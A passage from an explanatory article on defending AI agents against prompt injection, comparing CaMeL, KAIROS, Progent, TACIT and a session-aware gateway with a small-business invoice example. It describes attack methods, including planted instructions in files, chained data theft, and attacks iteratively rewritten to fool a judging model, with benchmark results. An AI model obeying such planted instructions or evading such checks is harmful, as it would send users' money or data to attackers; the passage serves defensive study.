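`likelihood ratio ≈ (78.2 / 82.7) / (11.5 / 47.0) ≈ 3.9`

The same calculation gives about 18 for KAIROS and 108 for CaMeL. CaMeL's figure is very uncertain, because 0.2% of 629 cases is a single attack. All three figures also depend on AgentDojo's mix of attacks. Still, they show that checking the action can provide evidence about a request when checking its origin provides none.

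CaMeL's policies matter as much as its two models. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Two other attacks exploited a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file listed, so the attacker regained control without reaching the planner. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

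That paper also finds the same leftover cases in four independently built systems, and argues that they show a general limit of information-flow control. In one, the user tells the agent to pay whatever a document says, which CaMeL's designers exclude from the attacks it is meant to stop. Ana's request is close to this, since an invoice is a document that asks for money. In another, which is partly a scoring error, the agent books the right hotel but quotes a review that mentions the attacker's hotel, and AgentDojo counts the mention as a successful attack.

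Splitting the agent into two models may be unnecessary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system called TACIT that tracks data through a single agent loop. It completes about as many tasks as CaMeL, and its only recorded failure was the hotel review.

Open-ended work remains difficult for these systems. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks reveal their later steps only as the agent proceeds, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded against Progent, but it completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected GPT-4o agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of that test because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. Paying invoices from known suppliers is much more predictable, so Ana would probably see a smaller drop in completed tasks than these averages suggest.

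### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Permitted steps can still together cause a leak, as when Ana's assistant reads Delta Paper's contract and then emails Orion Print. A rule that checks one step at a time would allow both. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes keeping a record of the session and checking each new action against it.

A gateway between the agent and its tools puts every proposed action through six checks, and refuses it if any of them fails:

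1. The sender must have a known identity in the chain of people and agents.
2. The action must fall within the sender's scope and remaining budget, and must not complete a banned combination with earlier actions.
3. It must belong to this task and this version of the policy, so that nobody can replay an old request.
4. A high-impact action needs an approval that works only once and only for that exact action.
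5. The gateway must be able to record the action before it runs.
6. The action must match a description of the task that the user or company set at the start.

For the combinations, the gateway sorts tools into types, such as "read confidential data" and "send externally". If *X* is the set of banned pairs, it applies this rule:

`refuse action a if {type(a), type(b)} ∈ X for some earlier action b`

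Some attacks avoid every banned pair of actions by adding a step. An agent might read a confidential file, write its contents into a second file and send the second file to a colleague. The gateway can therefore also ban longer sequences, even when harmless actions occur between the steps.

The budgets limit totals, including the number of irreversible actions and a score for possible damage. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent with a budget of two transfers could not make a third. Delegating a job doesn't reset the count, because each agent's count includes what the agents above it in the chain have already used.

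Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that the list of banned combinations covers every such outcome and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway admits actions one at a time. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for planted instructions, the full list blocked all 544 data-theft cases. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

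Security staff would write this list for each area of work. The tests needed only three to nine pairs per area and at most eight longer sequences, so a company could manage the task. Ana would depend on the maker of her assistant to write the list and sort the tools correctly. In one benchmark, the check missed two kinds of data-export tool because the test's classifier had labeled them as ordinary writing.

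To test the gateway without relying on the model to resist the attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. Theft of data and money fell to zero in all four areas of work. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for those that alter records or bookings. Most of the 18 attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's own task.

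The checks add little delay, taking 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases on an idle computer. The bigger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user approved them. All of this evidence is from artificial benchmarks, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks used to test the system.

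Checking earlier actions helps less with Ana's forged invoice, because the fraud and the job she wants done both consist of reading an email and then making a payment. If the gateway banned that combination, the assistant could never pay a bill it had read. Muruaga's design lifts a ban when the task description explicitly authorizes both types of action, as Ana's would. The forged invoice then passes the combination check, and a list of permitted accounts has to stop it.

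Single harmful actions are a more general weakness. In InjecAgent's "direct harm" cases, which often need just one permitted action, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded. The gateway also keeps its history only until the session ends, so an agent could read Delta Paper's contract on Monday and email Orion Print on Tuesday without the gateway connecting the two.

Several agents sharing one allowance can overspend it if they act at about the same time, like the four payment agents in the earlier example. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same money.

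A payment that times out is harder still to handle, because it may have gone through. Releasing the reserved money could let the assistant pay Delta Paper twice, but keeping it reserved forever could prevent the assistant from paying another supplier. Zhou and Zhang suggest holding the reservation until the bank reports what happened. Banks can recognise an exact repeat by its identifier, but the identifiers won't match if an agent responds to the timeout by splitting the payment in two or trying a different tool.

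### When a model writes or applies the rules

Many of these systems also use a language model, because fixed rules alone refuse too many actions. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse every uncertain action instead of using a second model, it stopped about as many attacks as before, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1% to 42.7%.

That model has to read some of the untrusted text to judge it, so an attacker can try to persuade it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against KAIROS when another AI system rewrote them over six rounds to get past the defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had given a document some authority, and the judging model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. The attacker could see only whether each attempt worked. An attacker who knew how the judge operated would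 probably do better.

Progent's policy writer is similarly exposed when it revises a policy after reading outside data. Shi and colleagues tested this by planting instructions to permit the attacker's tools and automatically approving every policy change. The attack success rate rose only slightly, but this may be due as much to GPT-4o's resistance to those particular instructions as to the design.

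CaMeL's planner reads only Ana's request, so it is harder for strangers to manipulate. Like any model that turns her words into rules, it can still misinterpret her request, and every later check will then enforce that mistake.

The sensible arrangement is to let a model decide only within limits it can't change. KAIROS's judge can approve an action that the fixed policy left undecided, but it can't overturn the policy's refusal. If the fixed policy bans transfers to accounts Ana hasn't confirmed, a fraudster who completely deceives the judge still can't get the money sent to a new account.

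### Can software know what Ana meant?

A critic could say that these checks miss the point because no program can read Ana's intent. Hempel and colleagues largely agree, writing that a user's intent "can rarely be fully specified in advance". They promise only that KAIROS will stop the actions it refuses, not that it will always refuse the right ones. Even the "intent" check in *Bounded Agents* compares an action with a list of permitted resources and action types that somebody wrote at the start.

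The invoice on which Delta Paper overcharges Ana would pass all three checks. Her Progent rules allow the payment because the payee is on her list and the amount is below €2,500. CaMeL would take the account from her records and accept the amount under the looser rule. *Bounded Agents* would treat the payment as a permitted action within budget. For payments like this one, the likelihood ratio is back to 1.

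But much of what Ana wants leaves a record. If she ordered the paper through a system that stores the price, a rule could compare the invoice with the order:

`allow pay_invoice when amount <= order_total`

This would stop the overcharge without requiring the software to work out what she intends. A list of paid invoice numbers would catch most reminders that the assistant mistakes for new bills, and if she recorded that she was disputing a delivery, the software could hold payments to that supplier. Businesses already match invoices with orders and deliveries because a human bookkeeper can't read the owner's mind either.

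These rules need data that the checking program can reach and the fraudster can't alter. Ana has to keep the records up to date, or the rules will block payments she wants. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish between whether a policy matches what the user permits and whether software enforces it. Better software helps mainly with enforcement. If Ana decided this morning to pay Delta Paper late because a customer owes her money, but told nobody, all three systems would still let the payment through.
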